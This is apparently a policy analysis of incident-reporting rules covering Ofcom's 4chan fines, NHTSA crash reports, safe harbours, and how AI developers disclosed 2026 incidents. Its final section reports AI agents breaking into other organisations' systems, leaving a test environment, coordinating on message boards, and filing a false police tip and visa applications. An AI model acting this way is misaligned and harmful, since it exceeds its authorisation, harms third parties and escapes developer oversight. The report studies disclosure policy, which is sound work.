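Katten's *Lessons learnt from Ofcom's first enforcement of the Online Safety Act* gives the main dates. Ofcom opened an investigation into 4chan on 10 June 2025 and issued a provisional finding on 13 August. Two weeks later, 4chan sued Ofcom in an American court. On 13 October, Ofcom fined 4chan's operator £20,000, plus £100 a day starting the next day. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into 4chan and its compliance with duties to protect its users*, the daily fine would run until the operator provided the information, for at most 60 days. It could therefore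 add no more than £6,000 and would end by 12 December.

4chan does not appear to have supplied the information in that time. By 2026 Ofcom had moved on to enforcing the underlying duties. The European Audiovisual Observatory reports that 4chan had until 2 April to carry out a suitable risk assessment, or face £200 a day for up to 60 days. A separate penalty of £100 a day applied to missing age checks.

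The case provides little evidence about whether a larger daily penalty would have worked, because 4chan objected to the law itself. Engadget's *UK regulator fines 4chan for ignoring Online Safety Act demands* reports that 4chan argued in its lawsuit that British enforcement violated Americans' freedom of speech. A company that doesn't accept a regulator's authority, and has little property the regulator can reach, may ignore a large penalty as readily as a small one. Frontier developers with offices and paying customers in Europe are easier to pressure.

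Some of the information Ofcom requested may not have existed, since its later order to carry out a suitable risk assessment suggests that 4chan had no adequate one to hand over. The provisional decision by Ofcom (2025) allowed for this by letting the operator explain why it didn't hold the information. A daily penalty for failing to hand over a document should include this option, or a company may have to choose between paying indefinitely and writing something false. The missing revenue figure caused a different problem, because Ofcom's maximum fine depends partly on a company's worldwide revenue. A regulator that may need to base fines on revenue should get the figure before a dispute begins.

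### Knowing that something is missing

In each of these cases, the law imposed a known duty on a known holder of the information, and an outsider could see that the information was missing. A Dutch requester could count the days since sending a letter, and Ofcom knew that its two questions had gone unanswered.

Incomplete answers are harder to detect. It took an expert to show that Microsoft's documentation was inadequate, and King County could claim for years that it had handed over everything. Yousoufian had asked about a specific subject and had reason to keep looking. Similarly, a regulator that has received a short notice of an AI incident knows what to ask about. It can request logs, test the developer's explanation and fine the developer for each day that the full report is late. If the developer conceals the incident entirely, the regulator has no specific incident to investigate.

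## Crash reports from automated vehicles

Since 2021, companies that make or operate automated vehicles in the United States have faced a hard deadline for reporting crashes and a penalty that can grow with each day of delay. The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois set a hard deadline but no daily penalty. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency, has received thousands of crash reports under this system. Its two best-known disputes over these reports are with Cruise, which reported a crash on time but left out the worst part, and Tesla, which filed many reports months after the crashes.

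### Which crashes count

NHTSA issued its *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) on 29 June 2021 and served it on 108 companies, according to Inside Global Tech (2021). The order covers automated driving systems, which do all of the driving in at least some conditions, as in Waymo's robotaxis. It also covers Level 2 driver-assistance systems, such as Tesla's Autopilot, which steer and control the speed while a human driver watches the road. It applies to a crash only if the system was in use during the crash or in the 30 seconds before.

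Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* explains that NHTSA eased its crash-reporting order after speculation early in 2025 that the new administration would repeal it. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) took effect on 16 June 2025 and runs for three years from its issue in April. Its deadlines start when a company receives notice of a crash.

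| What happened | Which systems | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| A death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | Both | Five days |
| A vehicle needed towing | Automated driving only | Five days |
| Other crashes with over $1,000 of damage, or with less damage if the automated vehicle crashed alone or struck something | Automated driving only | 15th of the next month |
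| Important new information about a five-day report | Both | 15th of the next month |

"Notice" includes information "from any internal or external source and in any form", such as a customer's complaint, a news story or data from the car, even if the company hasn't verified it. A legal review therefore doesn't delay the deadline.

Before the amendment, companies had one day to report a crash involving a death, a hospital trip or a vulnerable road user, and had to send an update on the tenth day. NHTSA explains the change in its *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, prepared for the order's renewal in 2026. The one-day limit forced companies to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, although NHTSA often didn't follow up for several days. Some commenters also said the limit made inaccurate reports more likely. Most companies contacted the agency directly after a particularly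 noteworthy crash anyway. A deadline much shorter than the regulator's response time seems to achieve little, except in an emergency.

The amendment also ended a requirement to file a report every month even if there was nothing new. This reduced paperwork but removed a small check on honesty, because a company hiding a crash can now stay silent instead of falsely stating each month that it has nothing to report.

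NHTSA received 14 comments on the renewal, many of them proposing changes, and decided to keep the order as it was.

### The penalty for each day

A company that fails to respond "timely, fully, or truthfully" can owe up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a cap of $139,356,994 for a related series of violations. Because incomplete reports are also violations, a company can't count on a vague report to stop the daily penalty. NHTSA can settle for less than the maximum.

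The penalty for one late report would pass California's $1 million maximum for a late AI incident report after 36 days and reach its own cap after almost 14 years. The cap is much more likely to matter when a single fault delays many reports.

### What the companies filed

The number of filings greatly overstates the number of crashes. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, went through the filings on automated driving systems since 2021:

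| | Number |
|---|---|
| All filings | 3,773 |
| Superseded versions of a report | −437 |
| System not confirmed as in use, or crash in a parking lot | −305 |
| Further reports of the same crash | −363 |
| Distinct crashes | 2,668 |

NHTSA found that duplicate reports from different companies did little to help investigations and sometimes caused confusion. Since 2025, generally only one company has to report each crash, unless another has materially different information.

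Many of the crashes were minor. Jang used a language model to judge, from the companies' descriptions, which of 2,450 crashes a reasonable person would report to the police. The model classed about a quarter as definite or possible cases. This isn't evidence of over-reporting, because the order is meant to collect minor crashes too. Over-reporting would be cheap, though. NHTSA estimates that each report takes two hours, which comes to about $250 at the average labour cost it uses. If a company were certain to be fined one day's maximum penalty for a missed report, filing would cost less than the expected penalty whenever the chance that a crash is reportable exceeded about 1%.

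Gaps in the reports reduce their value to researchers, and a longer form doesn't necessarily produce more information. *Not All Synthetic Data Are Equal* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2026) used 1,477 crashes from July 2021 to June 2025, after removing duplicates and records with missing fields. *Data-Driven Analysis of Crash Patterns in SAE Level 2 and Level 4* (2025) used 2,703 records with 137 data fields each, but combined or dropped fields until 36 remained.

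Companies also fill in the driver type field differently. When nobody is at the wheel, Waymo enters "None", while Cruise entered a remote operator. Jang found that filtering the 2021 to 2024 crashes for "None" returns 455 from Waymo and one from all other companies combined.

The written descriptions often omit facts that the same company recorded elsewhere on the form. Jang found that they didn't mention the injury in at least 7.5% of injury crashes, or the airbag in at least 17.9% of crashes where one deployed. The regulator still had these facts, so the omissions didn't conceal them from it. The descriptions may also favour the company. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact indicated that the automated vehicle had struck the other party. The language model, given only the descriptions, classified seven of these crashes the same way. Jang attributes the difference to the way operators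 frame events, though some of it could be model error.

The public often can't read the descriptions, because companies can ask NHTSA to keep three fields confidential: the description, the software version, and whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for. Lambert (2026) found in *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* that Tesla redacts 99.9% of its descriptions, while GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none. NHTSA still receives the full text, so Tesla's redactions limit only public scrutiny. Lambert has been matching the unredacted details, such as the city and time of the crash, to press reports of fatal accidents.

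The public files give only the month and year of each date, so outsiders can spot a report that is months late but not one that misses the five-day deadline by a week.

### Better detection makes a company look worse

Tesla files about 85% of all reports on driver-assistance systems, nearly 4,000 by Lambert's count. It has a very large fleet with these systems, and it may also learn about more of its crashes than other carmakers do.

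NHTSA explains in *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* that some cars send crash data to the manufacturer almost immediately. Other manufacturers depend on owners to tell them about a crash, and an owner may not mention that the driver-assistance system was on. Suppose two carmakers each have 100 reportable crashes. One learns of 95 from its cars' data, and the other learns of 20 from customers. If both promptly report the crashes they know about, the first appears to have almost five times as many, though neither has broken the rules.

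The companies also don't have to report how far their vehicles travel. *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates* (2023) points out this omission, which leaves researchers dependent on the mileage the companies choose to publish. A company with 50 crashes in 100 million miles has a lower crash rate than one with 10 crashes in 5 million miles, but the order's data would show only the number of crashes. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) therefore considers the data useful for monitoring incidents but insufficient for comparing companies' safety.

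How severe a crash appears can depend on company practice. Jang counted 1,052 crashes that involved at least a minor injury, an airbag deployment or a tow. Of these, 668 qualified only because the automated vehicle was towed. Fleet operators tow a car that can't resume driving on its own, whether or not it is badly damaged, and each tow means the crash must be reported within five days.

AI incident counts have the same weakness, since they also rise with usage and better monitoring. To avoid penalising good monitoring, regulators could collect figures on usage and on the share of activity each developer monitors, and publish them with the incident counts.

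### Cruise leaves out the dragging

Cruise, majority-owned by General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. The dates up to September 2024 come mainly from NHTSA's *Consent Order*, its settlement with Cruise.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 October 2023 | A hit-and-run driver knocks a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car. The car hits her and stops, then moves again and drags her about 20 feet |
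| 3 October | Cruise gives NHTSA a video that includes the events after the crash, then files its one-day report without mentioning the dragging |
| 11 October | Cruise files its ten-day report, again without the dragging |
| 3 November | Cruise describes the dragging in an updated report |
| 2024 | The California Public Utilities Commission fines Cruise $112,500 over the incident |
| 26 September 2024 | Cruise and NHTSA settle for $1.5 million |
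| November 2024 | Cruise admits to federal prosecutors that it submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agrees to pay a $500,000 criminal fine |

NHTSA asserted that Cruise knew about the dragging when it filed both October reports. The one-day deadline doesn't explain the omission well, because a company that had run out of time could have added the missing facts in its second report. Cruise then reviewed its earlier filings and added details about its system's role in four other crashes, all at low speed and without severe injuries.

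The omission also seems unlikely to have been a simple attempt to hide the dragging from NHTSA, which already had the video. The written reports, unlike the video, were due to enter a public database. Whatever the motive, the video let NHTSA establish what the reports had left out. AI regulators could similarly ask developers for the relevant logs along with a written account.

The $1.5 million was a negotiated lump sum. The consent order notes that each day of a violation counts separately, but it shows no daily calculation. One can still compare the sum with the daily maximum. The first report stayed uncorrected for 31 days and the second for 23, a total of 54 days. At the 2025 rate:

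54 × $27,874 = $1,505,196

The match may be a coincidence, since the rate was slightly lower in 2023 and the settlement also covered Cruise's other reports. But it gives an idea of the pressure on Cruise, whose penalty could grow by about $56,000 for each day it left both reports uncorrected. The criminal fine was also a fixed sum set by agreement. SFist (2024) noted that California's $112,500 was small compared with the federal penalty.

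The settlement also required Cruise to submit a plan for more objective reporting. For at least two years, the company had to give NHTSA regular figures on its mileage, traffic violations and software updates. NHTSA doesn't collect mileage data from companies under the general order.

### Tesla's late reports

On 19 August 2025, NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla's crash reporting (*Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements*, 2025). Many of Tesla's reports concerned crashes that had happened several months or more earlier, although most were due within one or five days of notice. Tesla filed many of these reports in a single batch and others on a rolling basis. According to NHTSA (2025), Tesla blamed the delays on a data collection problem that it said it had fixed.

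In its first letter, *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), NHTSA listed 123 potentially late reports and asked when Tesla had first received notice of each crash. It also asked about system outages and possible faults in the cars' communication modules. NHTSA sent a revised *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) in October, with answers due by 21 November.

In the letters, NHTSA also cited allegations that Tesla had not reported some crashes it knew about from customers' claims. It asked why Tesla had not reported a crash, covered in the press, that killed four people. If Tesla should have reported these crashes, the problem includes missing reports as well as late ones.

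More than 15 months after opening the audit, NHTSA has apparently neither closed it nor announced a penalty.

The amount Tesla owes could depend on when it received notice of a crash. Suppose a car sends crash data to Tesla in January, a fault keeps the data from reaching the reporting team, and an employee finds it in June. A report filed the next day is about five months late if Tesla received notice in January, but on time if it received notice in June. The order's broad definition of notice supports the January date, since it includes vehicle reports and information from internal sources. But NHTSA also asked when the first employee learned of certain crashes, which suggests it considers that date relevant too.

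The same question applies to AI developers' unread logs. A law that counted these logs as notice would push developers to search them quickly, but it could also punish developers for keeping detailed logs.

If all 123 reports were late and NHTSA sought the maximum, the penalty would grow by about $3.4 million a day:

| Days each report was late | Maximum penalty, if NHTSA treats the reports as one series |
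|---|---|
| 10 | $34 million |
| 30 | $103 million |
| 41 or more | $139 million (the cap) |

A company whose reports were already several months late would therefore have little financial reason to file them. Tesla filed its reports anyway, perhaps because it didn't expect to pay close to the maximum penalty, or because it expected NHTSA to learn of the crashes from someone else.

### Late but disclosed, prompt but incomplete

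| | Cruise | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Apparent failure | Honesty: on-time reports left out the dragging | Timeliness: reports arrived months after the crashes |
| Reports involved | Two on the October crash, plus four others that Cruise amended | 123 |
| Evidence of the problem | A video of the crash | The crash dates in Tesla's own reports |
| Penalty under the order | $1.5 million | None announced, with a maximum of about $139 million for one series |

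A regulator that judged companies only on how quickly they reported crashes would have rated Cruise perfect and Tesla poor, even though Tesla's late reports disclosed crashes that NHTSA might otherwise have missed.

Cruise had much more to lose from the crash than from the penalty. California's Department of Motor Vehicles revoked its licence, and Cruise suspended driverless operations nationwide and recalled all 950 of its cars, according to Chapman (2024) of the Associated Press. The $1.5 million penalty comes to about $1,600 per recalled car. If Cruise hoped that saying less would save its licence, another $56,000 a day was unlikely to change its mind. Under the earlier reporting condition, Cruise stood to lose so much by disclosing that only a high chance of exposure could have made honesty the better choice.

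Even the maximum penalty would be small for Tesla. It would equal about $54 for each of the 2.6 million vehicles in the audit, or roughly half a day of the company's 2024 revenue of about $98 billion. But filing a report costs Tesla very little, so a penalty of $27,874 a day should be more than enough to make it file routine reports on time. If Tesla's explanation is right, the penalty didn't work because the people responsible for reporting didn't know about the crashes.

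To find such faults before they delay real reports, regulators could require companies to send a simulated crash signal through their systems every month and record whether it reaches the reporting team. AI developers could test their monitoring similarly by planting a simulated incident in their logs and timing how long it takes someone to find it.

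## Schemes that reward prompt reports

A regulator can reward prompt reports instead of punishing late ones. One way is a safe harbour, which protects people who report in time and in good faith from some penalty or liability. Aviation authorities in the United States and Denmark offer one for honest mistakes, and the US Environmental Protection Agency offers one to companies that disclose their own violations. All three schemes have attracted many reports, but companies have mostly disclosed paperwork failures to the environmental agency.

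### Ten days for American pilots

In the mid-1970s the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which lets pilots, air traffic controllers and others report safety problems. The reports go to NASA, which can't punish anyone and removes names before sharing what it learns. If the FAA finds from other evidence that a pilot broke a rule, it can still record the violation. But it waives the fine or licence suspension if the pilot reported the event to NASA within ten days.

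The waiver doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents or pilots who turn out to be unfit to fly. It also excludes pilots whom the FAA has found in violation within the previous five years. It therefore applies mostly to honest mistakes that ended without harm, which the American AI laws largely don't cover.

NASA received about 400 reports a month in the early years and roughly 100,000 a year shortly before the pandemic. This is weak evidence of growing candour, because filing has become easier and a pilot who might have broken a rule has good reason to spend a few minutes on a report that could save their licence. There is also little evidence that the scheme makes flying safer. Congressional auditors found in 2004 that the FAA and NASA had no formal national programme to measure its effectiveness (Toffel and Short, 2008, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*).

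Collisions between aircraft and wildlife provide a better check on how complete reporting is. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* cites an estimate that 91% of wildlife collisions involving commercial aircraft reached the FAA's reporting systems. However, a pilot who reports hitting a bird isn't admitting a mistake, so the share of mistakes that get reported is probably lower.

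### Denmark's protected duty to report

In 2001 Denmark made it compulsory to report aviation incidents, and anyone who failed to do so could be fined. People who reported an incident within 72 hours could not be prosecuted or disciplined for it, and revealing their identity became an offence. The protection excluded accidents, sabotage and errors caused by alcohol or drugs.

Danish air traffic control received more than 900 reports in the first year, up from about 15 a year before. Reports of aircraft flying closer together than the rules allow rose much less, from about 15 to between 40 and 50.

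Flying in Denmark is very unlikely to have become three times as dangerous in a year, so most of the increase in these serious reports probably came from controllers being more candid. If the true number had been about 45 all along, controllers had previously reported only a third of them. The other 850 or so reports concerned lesser events. Some were presumably trivial, while others were near misses that nobody used to write down. The totals don't separate the two or show that flying became safer. Because Denmark introduced the protection and the duty together, we can't tell from the figures which mattered more.

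### Twenty-one days for polluters

Since 1995 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has reduced fines for companies that find, disclose and correct their own violations. To qualify, a company must disclose a violation within 21 days of discovering it, without prompting from the government, and usually correct it within 60 days. The EPA still charges whatever the company saved by breaking the rules. It waives the punitive part of the fine entirely if the company found the violation through systematic audits, and reduces it by 75% otherwise.

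Suppose the normal fine is $100,000, of which $10,000 is money the company saved. A company that found the violation in a systematic audit pays $10,000, and one that found it by chance pays $32,500. A company that waits until day 22 can lose the whole discount, although the EPA may still give it some credit for good faith.

According to the EPA Office of Inspector General's *Additional Internal Controls Would Improve the EPA's System for Electronic Disclosure* (2022), over 10,000 organisations disclosed violations at nearly 28,000 facilities between 1995 and 2020. The EPA received about 300 disclosures a year just before it opened an online portal in December 2015. Thompson Hine's *Where Have All My Disclosed Violations Gone* (2022) gives an average of more than 540 a year from 2016. The number has since stayed about the same, with 538 disclosures or agreements with new owners in fiscal 2025,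 according to EPA's *Enforcement and Compliance Assurance Annual Results Report* (2026).

The portal made disclosure easier without making the discounts more generous, so convenience probably explains much of the increase. The EPA has little idea what the extra reports achieved. It had no performance measures for the portal, and five of its ten regional offices told the Inspector General that they weren't screening disclosures for crimes or imminent hazards. The agency had refused a discount over such concerns fewer than 12 times in 25 years, which may be because serious cases are rare or because too few people were looking for them.

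### Why companies confessed to paperwork failures

*Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) compared about 3,400 self-disclosed violations from 1994 to 1999 with violations the EPA found on its own. Failures to report or keep records made up 91.5% of the disclosed violations but only 17% of the others. The average fine before any discount was $5,674 for a disclosed violation, compared with $17,800 in the EPA's administrative cases and $527,236 in court cases.

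The way the EPA calculates discounts may explain this. Suppose the punitive part is a share *x* of the fine, and the EPA has a probability *p* of finding the violation without the company's help. If the EPA waives the whole punitive part, disclosing is cheaper than staying silent when

*x* > 1 − *p*

The telephone company GTE failed to notify authorities about batteries containing sulfuric acid at 229 sites, which saved it $52,264. When GTE disclosed the violations, the EPA waived the punitive part of the penalty, which was $2.38 million, or 98% of the total. Disclosure therefore made financial sense if GTE saw more than about a 2% chance of getting caught. For a factory that saved $500,000 by running without a filter, and would owe another $500,000 as punishment, disclosure makes financial sense only if that chance is above 50%.

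The policy's conditions also exclude many serious violations. A company can't claim a discount for a problem that caused serious harm or that its legally required monitoring detected, and other rules already require immediate reports of large chemical releases. So the high share of paperwork failures partly reflects the EPA's rules as well as companies' choices.

A safe harbour limited to regulatory penalties would still leave an AI developer facing lost customers and lawsuits, much as the EPA keeps part of the fine. It would probably bring in reports of minor incidents first.

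### When companies disclose, and whether they improve

Companies seem to respond to both threats and rewards. *Coerced Confessions* (2008), by Jodi Short and Michael Toffel, found that facilities were more likely to disclose violations if they had recently faced enforcement measures, and also if they had immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed.

*Corporate Self-Policing and the Environment* found no evidence that inspections and enforcement increase disclosure. It compared 551 companies that disclosed a violation between October 1998 and September 2000 with 551 that had not used the policy but whose violations came to light anyway. This comparison makes any effect of inspections hard to detect, because the authorities presumably caught many companies in the second group by inspecting them.

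Toffel and Short matched 688 facilities that had disclosed violations to others in the same industries with similar enforcement records. After disclosure, accidental releases of toxic chemicals fell by 20% at the disclosing facilities relative to the others. The fall was 23% at facilities with clean recent records and 7% at those with recent violations, though the 7% could be chance. The published version, Toffel and Short (2011), reports that disclosing firms also complied better with regulations.

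These results are encouraging, but companies may have disclosed violations because they had already decided to improve. Facilities also report their own accidental releases, and those that disclosed violations to the EPA received 17% fewer inspections afterwards. Some of the fall in reported releases could therefore be due to weaker reporting by facilities that expected fewer inspections. An AI regulator that relaxed audits for developers who report promptly would have the same difficulty telling whether their safety had improved.

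### Proposals for AI

In its September 2026 brief, GovAI recommends piloting safe harbours to encourage candid, early reports. It would combine them with a broader reporting duty that covers near misses and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. India's AI governance guidelines keep the country's planned incident database separate from penalties, so that organisations can report problems without fear of punishment.

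People disagree about whether reports of near misses should be compulsory. The Frontier Model Forum thinks voluntary channels generally suit them better. But *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) points out that voluntary reporting in American healthcare missed incidents and produced data that researchers couldn't compare. It proposes running compulsory, voluntary and public reporting side by side. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* warns that a single system rarely serves both learning and punishment well, and suggests building separate ones. Denmark's law shows that a compulsory system can still protect the people who report.

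A safe harbour is worth only as much as the penalty it removes. In the 20 jurisdictions that *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* covers, only 22% of the relevant provisions are in binding law, and breaching many of the others carries no penalty to waive. A safe harbour would also be worth less in California, where the maximum penalty is $1 million, than in the EU, where fines are much larger.

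In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) suggest that developers in voluntary schemes pay a bond in advance and get it back in instalments if they take part in good faith. They would receive other developers' safety information only if they contributed their own, which would give them a reason to join.

With a bond, nobody has to sue a developer to collect the money, but someone still has to discover that it acted in bad faith. The incentive to report weakens as the developer gets its money back. If reporting an incident costs $20 million, an $80 million bond makes reporting worthwhile when at least one concealed incident in five is discovered. Once the developer has recovered half the bond, reporting is worthwhile only if at least one in three is discovered. A bond that stays at its full value until the developer leaves the scheme would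 avoid this problem.

### Protecting the report without excusing the harm

Safe harbours can shield negligence. A developer that carelessly let an agent break into another company's servers could escape punishment by emailing a report within three days, and developers that expect such protection might take less care to prevent incidents.

Legislators can reduce this risk by protecting the report but not the conduct behind it. A regulator could promise not to use a report as evidence but still punish the carelessness if logs, witnesses or an audit prove it. Victims could still sue. Under the FAA's scheme, the agency can similarly record a violation that it establishes independently.

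This narrower protection is fairer to victims, but it gives developers less reason to report. Lawyers who learn of an incident from a report can look for other evidence of it, even if they can't quote the report in court. It therefore makes sense to offer more protection for near misses, where nobody needs compensation, than for incidents that hurt someone. Legislators could also copy the limits on repeat use in both American schemes, so that a developer can't keep making the same mistake and receive protection each time it reports it.

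Kolt and colleagues would combine liability protection with sanctions for negligent or deliberate misreporting. A developer that knowingly files a false report should also lose its protection, so that the safe harbour rewards honesty as well as speed. Similarly, when the EPA's portal automatically waives a fine, the waiver depends on an accurate and complete disclosure.

### Combining protection with a daily penalty

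If a safe harbour ends at the deadline, a developer that misses it has no further reason to come forward. A daily penalty can maintain the pressure to report, but unless it is reduced for late confessions, it can also make staying silent cost less than reporting. A law could therefore protect developers that report on time, fine late ones for each day of delay, and reduce the total for any that come forward on their own.

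Suppose a developer's carelessness caused an incident that would normally lead to a $20 million fine. If the developer reports on time, the regulator waives 75% of the fine. The waiver shrinks by half a percentage point for each day the report is late, until it reaches 25% after 100 days. The developer also owes $100,000 for each late day, up to $20 million. If someone else exposes the incident first, the developer gets no waiver and owes $1 million a day, up to $100 million. In either case, the incident also costs the developer $20 million in lawsuits and damage to its reputation.

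| Days late | Total cost if the developer comes forward | Total cost if someone else exposes the incident |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $25 million | $40 million |
| 10 | $27 million | $50 million |
| 50 | $35 million | $90 million |
| 100 | $45 million | $140 million |
| 200 or more | $55 million | $140 million |

For the first 100 days, a developer that later comes forward loses $200,000 for each day it delays, $100,000 from the daily penalty and $100,000 from the shrinking waiver. To count as coming forward, the developer would have to report the incident before a regulator or journalist asked about it.

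If a concealed incident has a 50% chance of coming out after 100 days or more, silence costs the developer $70 million on average, so reporting is always cheaper. With a 30% chance, silence costs $42 million, and reporting is cheaper only for the first 85 days. With a 10% chance, silence costs $14 million, which is less than the cost of reporting on time. A regulator would have to raise the chance of exposure to get a developer in that last position to report.

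## How AI developers disclosed the incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computer systems or sent them false or unwanted submissions. The developers disclosed some of these incidents within weeks and others only after months. In the two cases with the clearest dates, most of the delay came before the developer noticed the incident, so a reporting deadline could have shortened only the time after that. A daily penalty might not have shortened the delay at all, because it is doubtful that any law required the reports.

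### Who told whom

A dash in the table means that the accounts cited here give no date.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer discovered it | When the affected organisation knew | When a regulator or security agency knew | When the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | July | Days later | Before OpenAI | EU AI Office, by October | 21 July |
| OpenAI, Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | Mid-August | 10 September | 15 September | 23 September |
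| Google, three companies | During an outside lab's test | – | – | – | Nearly two months later |
| Anthropic, three organisations | – | July | – | EU AI Office, by October | 30 July |
| Anthropic, a fourth organisation | January | August | – | – | August or later |
| Anthropic, false tip to Philadelphia police | July | Late September | 7 October | – | Autumn |
| Anthropic, visa applications | May and August | – | – | – | Autumn at the latest |

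According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the attack on Hugging Face's systems lasted roughly two and a half days, and OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it, days later. All of this happened in July, and OpenAI made its public announcement less than three weeks after the attack began.

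That announcement left out a good deal. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that in early August, OpenAI staff told a security conference that the agents had worked together through message boards. OpenAI also published a technical report and let an outside group investigate. No law required this staged reporting, which gave the public an early warning followed by a fuller account.

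Australia waited much longer. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports that the break-in happened on 18 June and that OpenAI notified Services Australia, the agency that runs the Medicare portal, on 10 September. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that collects press reports and OpenAI's statements, gives the other dates. OpenAI found the break-in in mid-August while reviewing old training and evaluation activity because of the Hugging Face attack. Services Australia read OpenAI's email on 11 September and told the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber intelligence agency, on 15 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 23 September.

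The portal was one of at least four Australian government sites that OpenAI's agents reached, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026). After Albanese spoke, the New South Wales premier said an OpenAI bot had also accessed a research database at the state's crime statistics bureau.

Less is known about Google's case, in which its Gemini model hacked three companies while an outside lab was testing it. Fischer and Presta report that Google waited nearly two months to tell the public, and only did so when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

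The main gap in Anthropic's disclosure of the visa applications is the date it discovered them. The model filed some in May and more in August, so either nobody had noticed the first batch by August or the company had noticed and not fixed the problem. Anthropic says it notified government agencies, presumably including the one that runs the visa site.

### Which delays a deadline could have shortened

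The next table splits each delay into detection lag and reporting lag. It also shows how much time two deadlines would have saved if they ran from discovery and the developer had met them. The calculations use 15 August for "mid-August".

| Incident | Detection lag | Reporting lag | Saved by a 72-hour limit | Saved by a 15-day limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | Days | None to the victim, under three weeks to the public | Nothing for the victim | Nothing for the victim |
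| OpenAI, Medicare portal | 58 days | 26 days | 23 days | 11 days |
| Google, three companies | – | Up to nearly two months, to the public | Up to nearly two months | Up to about six weeks |
| Anthropic, three organisations | – | Probably nine days or less, to the public | Probably six days or less | Nothing |
| Anthropic, a fourth organisation | About seven months | – | – | – |
| Anthropic, false police tip | Seven weeks to three months | One week to just over two | Four to 13 days | At most a day or so |
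| Anthropic, visa applications | – | – | – | – |

The nine-day figure for Anthropic assumes that it found its first three cases after OpenAI's announcement of 21 July.

The detection lag made up 69% of the 84 days between the Medicare portal break-in and the email, and at least three quarters of the total delay for the police tip. With a 72-hour limit, Australia would have heard about the break-in around 18 August, a real improvement but still two months after it happened. California's 15-day limit would have made almost no difference to the Philadelphia police.

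These savings also assume that the deadline covers notice to the affected organisation, but the deadlines in the new AI laws mostly cover reports to a regulator. If SB 53 had covered the Medicare incident, OpenAI would have owed a confidential report to California's Office of Emergency Services, and Services Australia would have learned of the break-in only if someone in California had told it. Even with a deadline for confidential reports, the public would not necessarily have learned about the Gemini incident any sooner.

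A fast notice also helps less if the recipient is slow to act. OpenAI sent its email to a public inbox that staff checked once a day. After reading it, Services Australia took four days to tell the signals agency, and it didn't contact OpenAI for details until 22 September, 12 days after the email. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) draws on emails and text messages that show delays in Canberra. A named contact for AI incidents at each large agency would cost very little and might have saved Australia a week.

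The date of discovery may be the hardest to establish. California alleges that in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had left the test environment and were misusing other organisations' resources. If so, a time limit that runs from actual discovery would have started when Hugging Face contacted OpenAI, while one with Illinois's "reasonable belief" trigger could have started weeks earlier. Twitter lost a dispute with the Irish privacy regulator over the same question of when the time limit started.

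### Why the developers waited

OpenAI said it waited so that it could finish investigating and then give the Australian agencies a detailed account. This reason has some merit, because a vague warning could lead an agency to look for the wrong problem, and OpenAI had several government sites to examine.

After nearly four weeks, OpenAI sent a five-paragraph email that named the affected page and described the weakness the model had used. This was not the complete account that was supposed to justify the wait, and Services Australia still had to ask for more. OpenAI could probably have sent most of this information in August.

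OpenAI apologised on 29 September. "We are sorry and working to do better in the future," it wrote, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026). According to Smalley and Greig's *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (2026), the company accepted that it should have done more to notify the government promptly in the days after it discovered the breaches. It also said that the model was for internal use and lacked some of the safeguards on its public products. This helps explain how the breaches happened, but not why the company failed to notify the government promptly.

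An unfinished investigation is a less convincing explanation for Google's timing, since the company spoke only when a reporter called, and the investigation is unlikely to have ended just then.

Another reason to wait, according to the economic models, is that reporting harms the developer. Albanese called the Medicare breach "unacceptable" and said the government was considering "possible law-enforcement and legislative responses". Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Sydney, told reporters, "We would prosecute humans who did such hacking." An OpenAI partner was also building a 612-megawatt data centre in Sydney that still needed state approval, and policy experts thought the incident could make such approvals harder to get. A developer that reports a break-in may therefore risk a criminal investigation and the loss of a large construction project, as well as bad press.

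Waiting seems to have made this worse for OpenAI. Associated Press' *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026) reports that Albanese complained specifically about how long the company took. After the apology, he said OpenAI had been constructive and open since the breach became public. Ministers would have been angry about the break-in even if they had heard of it in August, so it is hard to say how much the extra weeks hurt the company.

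### The duty that California's law did not create

California officials said the Hugging Face attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident require a death, an injury or a catastrophe, and the attack caused none of these.

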